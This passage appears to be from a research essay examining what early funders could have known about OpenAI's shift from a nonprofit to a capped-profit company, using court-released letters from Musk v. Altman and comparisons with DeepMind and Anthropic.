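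Each limited partner negotiated a cap on returns in advance, and anything above the caps went to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors the cap was 100 times the investment. As an invented example, suppose an investor pays $10 million for 1% of the company, so that the cap is $1 billion, and that later rounds do not dilute the stake:

| Total the company pays out | 1% share | Investor keeps | Nonprofit gets from this stake |
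|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 million | $200 million | nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $400 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion |

Until its returns reach $100 billion, this investor has the same incentives as a shareholder in any start-up. *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020), written in 2019, likewise compared the hundredfold cap to the returns from very successful early investments. The cap would determine who got the money if AI became extremely valuable, but it did almost nothing to reduce commercial pressure in the meantime, and OpenAI relied on its board for that.

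Later investors got lower caps, as OpenAI had said it expected. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* reports that Altman described the cap as "single digits now" in 2021. With a cap of eight times the investment, for example, the same investor could have received at most $80 million, and would have reached that limit once the company had paid out $8 billion.

TechCrunch's *The nonprofits accelerating Sam Altman's AI vision* (2023) found from tax filings that OpenAI's nonprofit had kept its financial assets, worth tens of millions of dollars, so it had not used donors' money to pay for the new company. But most of its staff and its research programme, which donors had paid for, had moved to the company.

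A funder reading the 2019 announcement could also see that the arrangement was fragile. OpenAI wrote that it might update the structure "as the world changes". The directors would judge whether a change served the mission, and past donors had no published right to object. In November 2023, the board removed Altman but had to take him back within days, which showed that its control was weaker than it had looked. The cap on investors' returns lasted until October 2025. *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* reports that investors can now earn unlimited returns, and that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company and Microsoft 27%.

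### From Microsoft's money to the departures

In the March announcement, OpenAI said it was focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make a return only after creating safe AGI. That changed four months later, in July 2019, when Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, about ten times what the nonprofit had received in donations by the end of 2018. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology and would refuse if a licence harmed the mission. He also said that licensing was meant to fund the work on AGI. A lab with one very large backer and rising costs may find it hard to refuse to license its technology.

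Microsoft was outside the first round, so the hundredfold cap did not apply to it. OpenAI did not publish Microsoft's cap.

In February 2020, *MIT Technology Review* published Karen Hao's report on OpenAI, based on three days at its office and interviews with nearly three dozen people, including current and former employees. Hao found a secretive, competitive lab whose need for money was eroding its founding ideals. She reported that Altman had told staff OpenAI must make money to do research, not the other way round. Some of her sources were anonymous, and unhappy people are often more willing to talk. But the report was the first detailed public account from inside OpenAI, and it agreed with what the lab's own announcements implied.

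Microsoft took its exclusive licence to GPT-3 that September. Paying customers could use the model, but only Microsoft got access to the underlying code. But OpenAI was still publishing its methods, as in the papers on scaling laws and GPT-3. In early 2021, someone reading the public record could have forecast that OpenAI would keep its strongest models private, but would have had less reason to expect it to disclose almost nothing about its methods for GPT-4 in 2023.

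On 29 December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei was leaving after nearly five years. It wrote that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project, which would probably focus less on product development and more on research. The project was Anthropic. Potential investors who read the announcement in early 2021 knew that OpenAI had said much the same about itself in March 2019 and had soon changed course.

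## Private letters and notes released in court

OpenAI's leaders had been discussing a for-profit structure for about twenty months when they announced its capped-profit company in March 2019. Outsiders know this because Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in 2024, claiming they had betrayed the charity he helped found. The case made public many letters, text messages and private notes, and OpenAI released more on its website. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* arranges most of the letters by date. The letters are the best evidence of insider knowledge because the people who wrote them did not know how things would turn out.

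The two opposing sides also selected these documents to support their own cases. Musk's side wanted to show that his co-founders had misled him, and OpenAI wanted to show that he had himself sought a for-profit company under his control. In one court filing, for example, Musk's lawyers said he had insisted that OpenAI remain essentially philanthropic. OpenAI then published fuller notes of the September 2017 call in which he had used those words. The notes showed that he had been asking how to turn the nonprofit into some kind of company that would still be essentially philanthropic.

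OpenAI blacked out parts of the letters it published, and people kept some subjects out of writing. In December 2018, Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware but preferred not to discuss either by email. A subject's absence from the released letters is therefore only weak evidence that nobody had discussed it.

### What insiders knew before the grant

Altman proposed the project to Musk on 25 May 2015. He imagined a lab whose technology would belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", and whose staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". A month later he explained that the researchers would get shares in Y Combinator, to avoid the conflict of interest that would arise if their reward depended on what they built. The phrase about compensation was therefore probably not an early sign of the capped-profit company. Altman also suggested five people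 to govern the lab, including Dustin Moskovitz, but the letters do not show whether anyone asked Moskovitz.

On 20 November 2015 Musk told Altman that including Y Combinator shares in people's pay would muddy their incentives, and that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company beside a charity. The released letters from before the grant contain no other proposal for a company, and OpenAI did not take Musk's advice. A funder who knew of his letter in March 2017 would have learned that OpenAI's largest donor did not object in principle to a for-profit form, and should have slightly raised their estimate of the chance that OpenAI would adopt one.

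The letters about salaries were a stronger warning. Hours before the launch in December 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and asked to raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016, when OpenAI's founding team had salaries of $275,000 plus Y Combinator shares, Brockman listed what competitors were paying. One researcher OpenAI wanted was getting $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in shares, and another was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares at Google. Musk told him to pay whatever it took. A year before Open Philanthropy's grant, OpenAI's leaders knew that much of what they had to match was stock, which a nonprofit cannot issue. Open Philanthropy could have found this out by asking how OpenAI meant to keep its staff.

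Insiders had privately settled the question of openness while Open Philanthropy was still treating it as unresolved. In January 2016 someone whose name is blacked out sent Musk Scott Alexander's essay "Should AI Be Open?", and Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. He took the "Open" in OpenAI to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk sent a one-word reply agreeing with him.

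Sutskever wanted future secrecy for safety, but he favored openness in the meantime partly because it would help recruitment. A few days before the launch, Musk had likewise written that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent. This motive, which readers of the announcement would not have known about, makes the promises of openness weaker evidence of long-term plans. The co-founders did not completely hide their reservation, however. In a draft answer to a *Wired* fact-checker in March 2016, Brockman wrote that giving away all research might not be the best approach in the longer term. A funder who asked about this directly a year later would probably have got much the same answer.

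The letters show that Musk and Sutskever disagreed about the role of computing in AI. In February 2016 Musk told Sutskever that linking many large networks together sounded like the right approach to AI, or at least a key part of it. Sutskever wrote that AI was out of reach because the field lacked key ideas, which came from top people. He added that computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell. He thought large clusters of machines were "very worth getting" but played a less important role.

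Seven months later, though, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing at list prices, over three years, in return for $10 million and help promoting Microsoft's cloud and software. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous, and wanted an arrangement that either side could leave at any time. Within four days Microsoft dropped the promotion and agreed to let either side leave. At list prices the original offer was worth twice Open Philanthropy's whole grant. So in September 2016 insiders already expected to use tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing, mostly at somebody else's expense, though nobody in the letters mentions billions.

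### The letters of summer 2017

Sutskever had changed his mind by 12 June 2017, when he wrote to Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. He wrote that in the past, a lab with more machines could run more experiments side by side but could not run one large experiment any faster. This advantage was small enough that a university could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors on a single experiment, so they could run one a hundred times bigger in the same time. The smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had therefore grown by a factor of 10 to 100. He said OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within one or two months.

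A month later he wrote that OpenAI had to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would require up to $12 million for equipment and $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. After that, spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year, though he believed AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". He compared computers to particle accelerators, saying that if the machine is too small, no amount of cleverness will reveal how the universe works.

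If the hardware bill started at $12 million and quadrupled every year (an invented rate), it would total $252 million over the first three years, more than eight times the Open Philanthropy grant. The total would pass $1 billion in the fourth year and $10 billion in the sixth. Sutskever concluded that the plan would need a lot of capital, and that this was the biggest element outside OpenAI's control.

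He was right about the money but wrong about much else. He expected robotics to be completely solved within three years, and AI to prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming competitions in the same period. None of this had happened by July 2020. He also expected OpenAI to have completely solved adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network, by the end of August 2017. He saw competition between AI agents in simulated games as a key path to AGI. In the released letters, Altman first reports fast progress on language in December 2018, two months before GPT-2. A funder who saw the July letter would have had good reason to expect OpenAI to seek a lot of capital, but should have discounted his confidence about what the capital would buy.

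### Did OpenAI know in "early 2017"?

OpenAI (2024) gives an earlier date in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a timeline it published during the lawsuit, which says it realised in "early 2017" that it would need billions of dollars for computing. If this is right, its leaders may already have known this when they accepted Open Philanthropy's money in March, and may or may not have told the funder.

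The letters OpenAI offers as evidence do not support such an early date. Two are from the summer: Musk's reply of 13 June and Sutskever's letter of 12 July. Under the same heading, OpenAI also reprints a February 2016 exchange in which Sutskever thought clusters mattered less than ideas. No released letter falls between 21 September 2016 and 12 June 2017, and the grant was made in the middle of this gap of almost nine months.

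The June letters also seem odd if Sutskever and Musk had already agreed that they needed billions. Sutskever explained from first principles to Musk, the lab's main donor, why it needed a few thousand more GPUs. Musk answered that they should find the least expensive way to keep computing from being a constraint. The first mention of a sum in the billions is in July, about three and a half months after the grant.

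In 2024, OpenAI also had a reason to prefer the earlier date, because it was arguing that necessity had forced it to change its structure. It may have meant only the first half of the year, or remembered a gradual change of mind as a sudden one. It attributes the discovery to its work on Dota 2, which was already under way by June, and Sutskever had probably been thinking about larger experiments for some time before he wrote about them. People at OpenAI probably knew in March 2017 that they would want much more computing than they had. They may already have been thinking in billions, but there is no dated evidence for it. Board papers, a draft budget for 2017 or messages from January to March of that year could settle this.

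Judging by the evidence released so far, OpenAI's own leaders had not yet written that the lab would need billions, so it would be unfair to blame Open Philanthropy for missing that need. It would be fairer to ask whether Open Philanthropy looked at OpenAI's computing plans at all, since the Microsoft deal alone would have shown that the lab's needs were large compared with its donations.

### The for-profit talks

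On 13 July 2017, the day after Sutskever's letter about costs, Brockman texted Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI. He wrote that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be right now, and that he and Sutskever agreed. This is the first record of the co-founders agreeing on a change to OpenAI's structure. Eight days later, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017 and become a for-profit doing research and hardware from 2018. They were also considering a merger with Cerebras, a start-up that designed AI chips.

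The talks became urgent on 11 August, when OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota 2. Musk called the win "the triggering event". By the end of the month Zilis thought a first round of $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy Brockman and Sutskever, who expected one data centre alone to cost $100 million.

But they disagreed about control. Musk wanted to own more than half of the shares and be chief executive, and he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose. Five days later Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the plan could leave him with absolute control over AGI. Musk replied that they should either start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding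 OpenAI until they committed to staying.

In the same letter, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement during the talks, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of financial return in two or three years had driven their own decisions, and that this was why they had not challenged Musk over control. Six months earlier, in March, Open Philanthropy had justified its grant partly by the shared values of OpenAI's leaders. The letter does not show that it had misjudged Sutskever and Brockman, since at the time of the grant there was no company to own shares in.

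The nonprofit survived, but its leaders still preferred a company. On 6 November 2017 Brockman wrote in his private notes that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", their name for a public benefit corporation. He worried about promising Musk otherwise, and wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because the promise would have been a lie if they set up a company three months later. He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert without Musk.

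Musk's lawyers quoted these lines as proof of deceit. In the fuller text that OpenAI published, Brockman ranks a company with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to start something new third. OpenAI says he and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms because they did not want to make a promise they might break. On either reading, eight months after the grant, two of OpenAI's leaders would have preferred not to run a nonprofit but were staying in one for the time being.

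Brockman's notes of the meeting also show how little the $1 billion pledge had meant. When it was first proposed, Musk had promised to cover whatever the other donors didn't. According to the notes, he now complained that he had provided 70% of the cash, that people named on OpenAI's website had given nothing, and that "dustin", presumably Moskovitz, had donated but never showed up. The 70% figure is plausible, since 70% of the contributions in the tax filings for 2016 and 2017 would be about $33 million, and AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's total at $38 million.

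Altman and his colleagues spent the winter looking for money. In January 2018 they considered selling a digital currency to raise $10 billion, but dropped the idea that month after members of the safety team raised concerns and Musk withdrew his support. Brockman reported that the people he approached had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". He still wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit because he thought the moral high ground was its biggest tool.

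Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher whom Musk had hired for Tesla, described the problem most clearly. On 31 January 2018 he wrote to Musk that computing power would be necessary to reach AGI, and "possibly even sufficient". He said OpenAI was burning cash and could not raise enough under its funding model to compete seriously with Google, and that publishing its work might even be helping Google for free. Becoming a for-profit would bring in investment, he wrote, but building a product would draw attention away from research, and investors might push the lab in the wrong directions.

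In the released letters, this is the earliest forecast of commercial pressure on OpenAI's research, and it was broadly right. But Karpathy was arguing for a merger with his employer, Tesla, which he said might have fully self-driving cars in two or three years and could use the proceeds to pay for the AI work. He could see no other way for OpenAI to get money on Google's scale within a decade. Musk was more pessimistic. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of mattering at 0% without a dramatic change in its execution and resources. Even with excellent information, people who saw that OpenAI needed capital could not predict where it would find it.

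By 25 March 2018 Altman was working on the capped-profit structure that OpenAI eventually chose. Zilis told Musk that four or five large companies might invest in return for profits capped at 50 times their money, and that they seemed willing to do so just to get access. The first investors' cap, a year later, was 100 times. When OpenAI published its Charter two weeks after her note, only insiders knew that the lab was already talking to investors, who may have been among the "stakeholders" the Charter mentioned.

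| Subject | Earliest released letter | First clear public sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing less research for the sake of safety | January 2016 | October 2016 |
| A plan for a for-profit company | July 2017 | March 2019 |
| A need for billions of dollars | July 2017 | March 2019 |
| A cap on investors' returns | March 2018 | March 2019 |

Only the first of these appears in a letter written before the grant. Insider knowledge was much more useful after March 2017 than before, and Open Philanthropy had a seat on the board from then on.

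### What Karnofsky heard, and what he could do

The letters contain one report of how the funder reacted. On 22 September 2017, two days after the talks collapsed, Zilis summarised a conversation with Altman for Musk. Altman had mentioned that "Holden was irked by the move to for-profit", and that Holden had potentially offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit but had not firmly committed. Altman "threw out a $100M figure" for this sum.

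This is third-hand evidence, since Musk was reading Zilis's summary of Altman's account of Karnofsky's feelings. Altman was also telling Musk that day how happy he was to keep the nonprofit, and a large possible donation would have made that look more practical. It isn't clear whether the $100 million figure came from Karnofsky or was Altman's own guess. Zilis had no obvious reason to invent the remark, though, and a funder that had paid for a place in a nonprofit's governance, as Open Philanthropy had, could be expected to be irked.

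If the report is accurate, Karnofsky knew of the for-profit plan within six months of the grant, when about $20 million of the grant was probably still unpaid. He may also have heard of the plan from friends. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, Open Philanthropy's advisers, both worked at OpenAI that year. According to Zilis's note, Brockman and Sutskever had kept the whole team informed during the talks, which annoyed Altman.

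A director can normally see an organisation's accounts, question its managers and vote on changes to its structure. After March 2017 Karnofsky could therefore have learned how little of the $1 billion had arrived, what the lab expected to spend, and which investors Altman was approaching. But he may have had to ask for this information, because he is not among the visible recipients of any released letter, and Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever negotiated the for-profit plan largely among themselves. He also owed OpenAI a duty as a director, so he may not have been free to tell his colleagues at Open Philanthropy everything he learned.

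Karnofsky was better placed to learn about the change than to influence it. In March 2018 Zilis described Adam D'Angelo as a potential fifth director, so Karnofsky probably had one vote in five. He could also try to persuade the other directors or offer money. A gift of $100 million would have covered almost two years of OpenAI's spending at its actual 2018 rate. But it was less than the $150 million that Brockman gave as an upper limit for 2018 alone, and 1% of the $10 billion he and Sutskever thought they would eventually need. Altman saw a definite path to only tens of millions of dollars in donations. Open Philanthropy could have delayed the change, but its money probably could not have prevented it.

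Karnofsky could still influence the terms of the new company, which OpenAI did not announce for another eighteen months. No released letter shows who asked for its protections, such as the limits on voting by directors with a financial stake. If he did, his board seat achieved something, even though the protections later proved weak. He could also have resigned publicly, which would have warned other donors but ended his influence and access.

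The seat had a different value for the Anthropic investment. By May 2021, Open Philanthropy's director had watched from inside as a nonprofit lab ran short of donations, looked for investors and turned into a company, so few people were better placed to advise Moskovitz on what might happen to the next lab.

### What people remembered later

Some of the evidence about insiders comes from their later recollections. In November 2024 Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had noticed at Baidu, from late 2014, that speech models improved with more data, larger networks and longer training. He said that seeing GPT-1's results in 2017 then persuaded him that language was the right area to apply this. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel that in 2017 he had written "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document in which he argued that a few basic inputs such as compute and data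 mattered far more than clever techniques.

Amodei's recollection about Baidu is well supported, because the Deep Speech 2 paper reported those measurements in 2015. The rest of his account is harder to use. He runs a company built on scaling, and he was speaking seven to nine years later, when scaling was known to have worked. He gave a year for the document but not a month. If he wrote it in the first quarter of 2017, Open Philanthropy's own adviser held a strong view about compute when it decided on the grant. If he wrote it in the summer, it fits with Sutskever's letters but has no bearing on the grant. His change of mind about language almost certainly came too late to affect the decision, since GPT-1 was a Transformer and Google did not publish that design until June 2017.

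The 2018 confidential talk, at which two people close to Open Philanthropy were said to take short timelines seriously, is weaker evidence still. The only source is a comment posted seven years later under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. The commenter had promised secrecy, so gave no names, dates or probabilities. Someone might easily remember "we should take this possibility seriously" as "we think this is likely", especially after it had come to look likely. The talk also came after the OpenAI grant, so it could help in judging only the Anthropic investment.

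Another participant wished that people would publish hashes of the beliefs they can't make public. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a text. Nobody can work out a long, unpredictable text from its hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different hash. If the speakers had posted a hash of their forecast in 2018, they could release the forecast today and anyone could confirm that they had not altered it. A dated file can be nearly as good as evidence. In the same discussion, someone who had worked on Tom Davidson's model of AI timelines recalled that its basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, more than a year before publication. Open Philanthropy could confirm this from its records, but nobody can check the account of the 2018 talk unless the speakers come forward.

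### The verdict of May 2026

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust, a legal duty to use gifts as their donors intended, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that on 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had to make the decision. AP reported that she adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims.

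Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. According to FindLaw, he argued that he discovered the breach only in 2022, when he concluded that OpenAI was operating as a for-profit business worth $20 billion. A 2022 discovery would have put both claims within the limits. OpenAI answered that the harm he complained of had happened earlier. The American Bazaar gives the cut-off dates as 5 August 2021 for the first claim, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for a third, presumably the one against Microsoft.

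*Musk v. Altman ends not with a bang, but a whimper* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) explains that the jury only had to find that Musk knew, or with reasonable diligence should have known, what was happening in time to sue. The letters help explain this finding. On 6 March 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft of the capped-profit announcement and told him that OpenAI was discussing a further investment of several billion dollars. Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the company.

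The verdict is of limited use for judging the early bets. The earliest cut-off date is more than four years after the OpenAI grant and ten weeks after Anthropic announced its investment. The jury also had to decide when a donor should have noticed something that had already happened, which is far easier than predicting it. A reasonably careful person could have learned from the newspapers in March 2019 that OpenAI had changed its corporate structure, even if they had no reason to expect it in March 2017.

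The court did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong, or whether it owed its early donors anything when it took on investors. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) notes that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. They did not rule on the argument by OpenAI's lawyers that Musk's gifts came without conditions.

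The jury also did not decide what other donors knew. Musk had Zilis's reports and an advance copy of the announcement, and a court would have to consider separately what a donor without them should have noticed. Open Philanthropy would have had an even harder time than Musk claiming that it found out late, because its director sat on OpenAI's board when the company was created.

Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Gonzalez Rogers had suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have known is a question of fact, and she thought substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

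## DeepMind and Anthropic as comparison cases

The court letters concern only OpenAI, whose course owed a good deal to the particular people who ran it. DeepMind and Anthropic help show how much of that course was typical. DeepMind's founders also feared what AI might do, and they sold their company to Google three years before the OpenAI grant. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI nearly four years after the grant. Jaan Tallinn invested early in both companies and has discussed his reasons and doubts at length.

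### What DeepMind could teach a funder in March 2017

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In a 2011 interview, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. Tallinn was an early investor and a director, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn*. When Google bought the company in January 2014, DeepMind insisted that Google set up an ethics board to oversee the use of its technology.

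Outsiders noticed the condition at once. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked what DeepMind was so worried about. Google had bought seven robotics companies in December 2013, one of them with US military contracts, and Lin and Selinger could not tell whether the board was a basic precaution or a last-ditch attempt to prevent human extinction. Google did not clarify. IEET's *Google’s DeepMind Ethics Board* (2016) compared the board to a unicorn, because nobody outside knew who sat on it or what it had decided.

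This silence was only modest evidence that the promise was empty. To use invented numbers, suppose that a funder in early 2017, before considering the silence, thought it equally likely that the board was working in private and that it existed mainly on paper. Suppose also that three years of silence had a 90% chance of occurring if the board existed mainly on paper, and a 45% chance if it was working confidentially. The funder should then put the chance that it existed mainly on paper at two in three. In either case, outsiders could not check or enforce the promise, because neither company had published its terms.

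The sale itself was more informative. In 2017, Open Philanthropy considered three labs as possible leaders: OpenAI, DeepMind and Vicarious. OpenAI was the only nonprofit, while DeepMind ran on Google's money and Vicarious on investors' money. This suggested that labs with this ambition usually needed private capital, and DeepMind's sale suggested that a lab's founders might accept a new owner to get it. Three labs are far too few to give a reliable rate, but anyone could have made this comparison in March 2017, and it was a better guide to OpenAI's future than the history of health insurers.

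### The talks on independence

Most of what outsiders now know about DeepMind's attempts to limit Google's control came out after the OpenAI grant:

| Date | What outsiders could learn | Bets it could inform |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google was buying DeepMind and had promised an ethics board | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| April 2016 | The board's members and decisions were still unknown | OpenAI and Anthropic |
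| October 2017 | DeepMind's new ethics unit was not the promised board, whose members were still secret | Anthropic |
| 2019 | The board reportedly owned any AGI that DeepMind might create | Anthropic |
| May 2021 | Google had ended years of talks on greater independence | Anthropic, but only just |

The October 2017 entry comes from Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017). The last two come from *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which summarised a *Wall Street Journal* investigation and mentioned the earlier report in *The Economist*. DeepMind's founders had apparently suggested giving the lab the same legal structure as a nonprofit, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense after the money it had put in. DeepMind had lost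 £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, more than five times what Anthropic was about to raise. A council made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's future work. DeepMind responded that it had explored various structures within the group and still had operational autonomy, which didn't contradict the report.

If the report is right, the founders' values were not enough to determine how DeepMind was governed. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for something close to the legal form that OpenAI had in 2015, and could not get it because someone else was funding the company. This would have been a useful warning for Open Philanthropy, which relied heavily on the values of OpenAI's leaders when it made its 2017 grant, but the report came out four years later.

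But a funder could not learn very much from this one case. Google bought all of DeepMind, while OpenAI's nonprofit board kept legal control when Microsoft invested in 2019. Losing the negotiation over independence also did not mean that DeepMind had given up on safety, and it kept a team of safety researchers throughout. The case supports the narrow conclusion that a safety promise is worth little to outsiders if the owner can interpret it in private.

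The report appeared on 21 May 2021, a week before Anthropic announced the investment, so the investors had very probably committed already. But Tallinn had known Hassabis since about 2011 and could have asked him how things were going at DeepMind.

Hassabis also hoped to manage the danger by keeping the best AI developers on one team. In April 2026 Tallinn told Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu, that Hassabis had wanted to build up a comfortable lead, then stop at some point and spend the lead on safety. The plan failed, Tallinn said, once there was OpenAI, and then Anthropic and xAI. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis, quotes its account of how this began. Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, listened to the lab's plans, and then backed OpenAI. Hassabis felt double-crossed. (The meeting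 must have taken place before OpenAI's launch in December 2015, whereas Silicon Republic says the ethics board convened in early 2016, so one of the dates may be wrong or there may have been two boards.)

Tallinn thinks much of Hassabis's effort has gone into navigating Google's internal politics. Hassabis's influence there depended on his position as DeepMind's chief executive, which he gave up in August 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that he would become Alphabet's chief scientist, while Koray Kavukcuoglu would run DeepMind and report to Google's chief executive.

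### Why Tallinn invested

Tallinn became worried about AI through Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and a four-hour conversation with him in 2009. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), he then put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said. In an earlier Manifold interview, he said that investing gives him a voice in a company, and that he is always a small investor because he tries not to speed companies up.

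This is hard to reconcile with his investment in Anthropic, since he led its first round. Both of his aims also assume that other investors would have funded the company without him. If so, his money displaced theirs and did little to speed up Anthropic. If not, there was no careless money to displace, and he helped create a competitor that might otherwise have started later or smaller. Dustin Moskovitz's defence of the OpenAI grant relies on a similar claim, that the lab could have found the money elsewhere.

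The evidence mostly favours Tallinn on this point. Anthropic's founders had helped write the papers on GPT-3 and the scaling laws, and they raised far more in a second round within a year. But the second round doesn't prove that anyone else would have led the first one as early, and its lead investor came from a similar circle of donors.

Tallinn had met regularly with Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI and had offered to pay for safety research there, but he never put money into OpenAI itself. When he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he got in touch immediately. He told Semafor that he had mixed feelings about the company, because a lab focused on safety was great but was also "proliferation", since another competitor might speed up the race.

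The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman illustrates this worry. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so in the earlier example a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 gave a safety level of 0.6. If a new lab becomes the runner-up and cuts the lead to 0.2, safety falls to 0.4. It returns to 0.6 only if the leader minds losing to the new lab less, by enough to reduce enmity by a third. A safety-minded lab could therefore make the race safer only if its competitors trusted it enough to slow down. In 2021 there was little reason to expect this of OpenAI. Anthropic's founders had just left it, partly because they doubted its commitment to safety, according to people Semafor spoke to.

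By April 2023 Tallinn thought his strategy had failed. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had published a letter calling for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI experiments, but Anthropic and other labs he had funded had not signed it. "Plan A failed," he said, complaining that people at the labs were concerned in private but avoided acting on it in public. He still considered Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but he was not sure that it, or anyone, should be building such advanced systems.

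This regret is more about the strategy than the company, and it came nearly two years after the investment. If Tallinn remembers his doubt about proliferation correctly, it is more useful for judging the decision, because it means he saw the main objection in 2021 and invested anyway.

### What the 2021 investors knew

Anyone deciding whether to fund Anthropic in May 2021 could use evidence that no funder had in March 2017: the scaling laws, GPT-3, Ajeya Cotra's forecast of billion-dollar training runs, OpenAI's capped-profit company and its deal with Microsoft, and the departure from OpenAI of the senior staff who were now asking for money.

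The investors also had better access. Anthropic's founders had seen OpenAI change while working there. Moskovitz could consult Holden Karnofsky, though Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei made him a less independent adviser on Anthropic.

Some of this evidence was a reason not to invest. OpenAI began partly because its founders did not trust Google to control AI, and Anthropic began partly because its founders did not trust OpenAI's approach to safety. Each time, people who were worried about a dangerous race added a competitor to it. A funder who noticed this in 2021 should have expected Anthropic to make the race more crowded, whatever else it achieved.

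### What Anthropic said about the frontier

In its first announcement in May 2021, Anthropic described itself as a safety and research company that would make large AI systems more reliable and easier to understand. It said it would spend the money it had raised on "computationally-intensive research to develop large-scale AI systems". Dario Amodei said the company's goal was to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them in a way that benefits people. He expected the company to concentrate on research "in the immediate term".

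An investor who read Amodei's statement carefully could not later claim that Anthropic had promised not to build or sell powerful models. Amodei listed capability first among his aims and mentioned deployment in the same sentence. What he said about research covered only the near future, and OpenAI had made a stronger statement of this kind in 2019 before quickly changing course.

Some people got a more reassuring impression from private conversations. After Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, Moskovitz said he had understood from Dario Amodei that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Gwern Branwen reported a similar impression from a conversation in October 2022, that Anthropic would train frontier models for research but not release anything better than its rivals had. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, which Tallinn says it could have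 released much earlier.

Neither recollection shows what Amodei told investors before May 2021, and an impression is much weaker than a promise. If the restriction mattered to the backers, the contract should have included it and defined exactly what it covered. For instance, a rule against releasing the best model would still allow a lab to train one and use it privately. Open Philanthropy's experience at OpenAI gave the 2021 investors good reason to ask for such details in writing.

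### From $124 million to the stock market

Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's second funding round in April 2022, when the company had about 40 employees. Tallinn invested again. The round raised $580 million, according to the EA Forum, so the first round made up less than a fifth of the total from the two rounds.

| Date | Source of money | Amount | Multiple of the first round |
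|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $124 million | 1 |
| April 2022 | Bankman-Fried, Tallinn and others | $580 million | 5 |
| Early 2023 | Google | $300 million | 2 |
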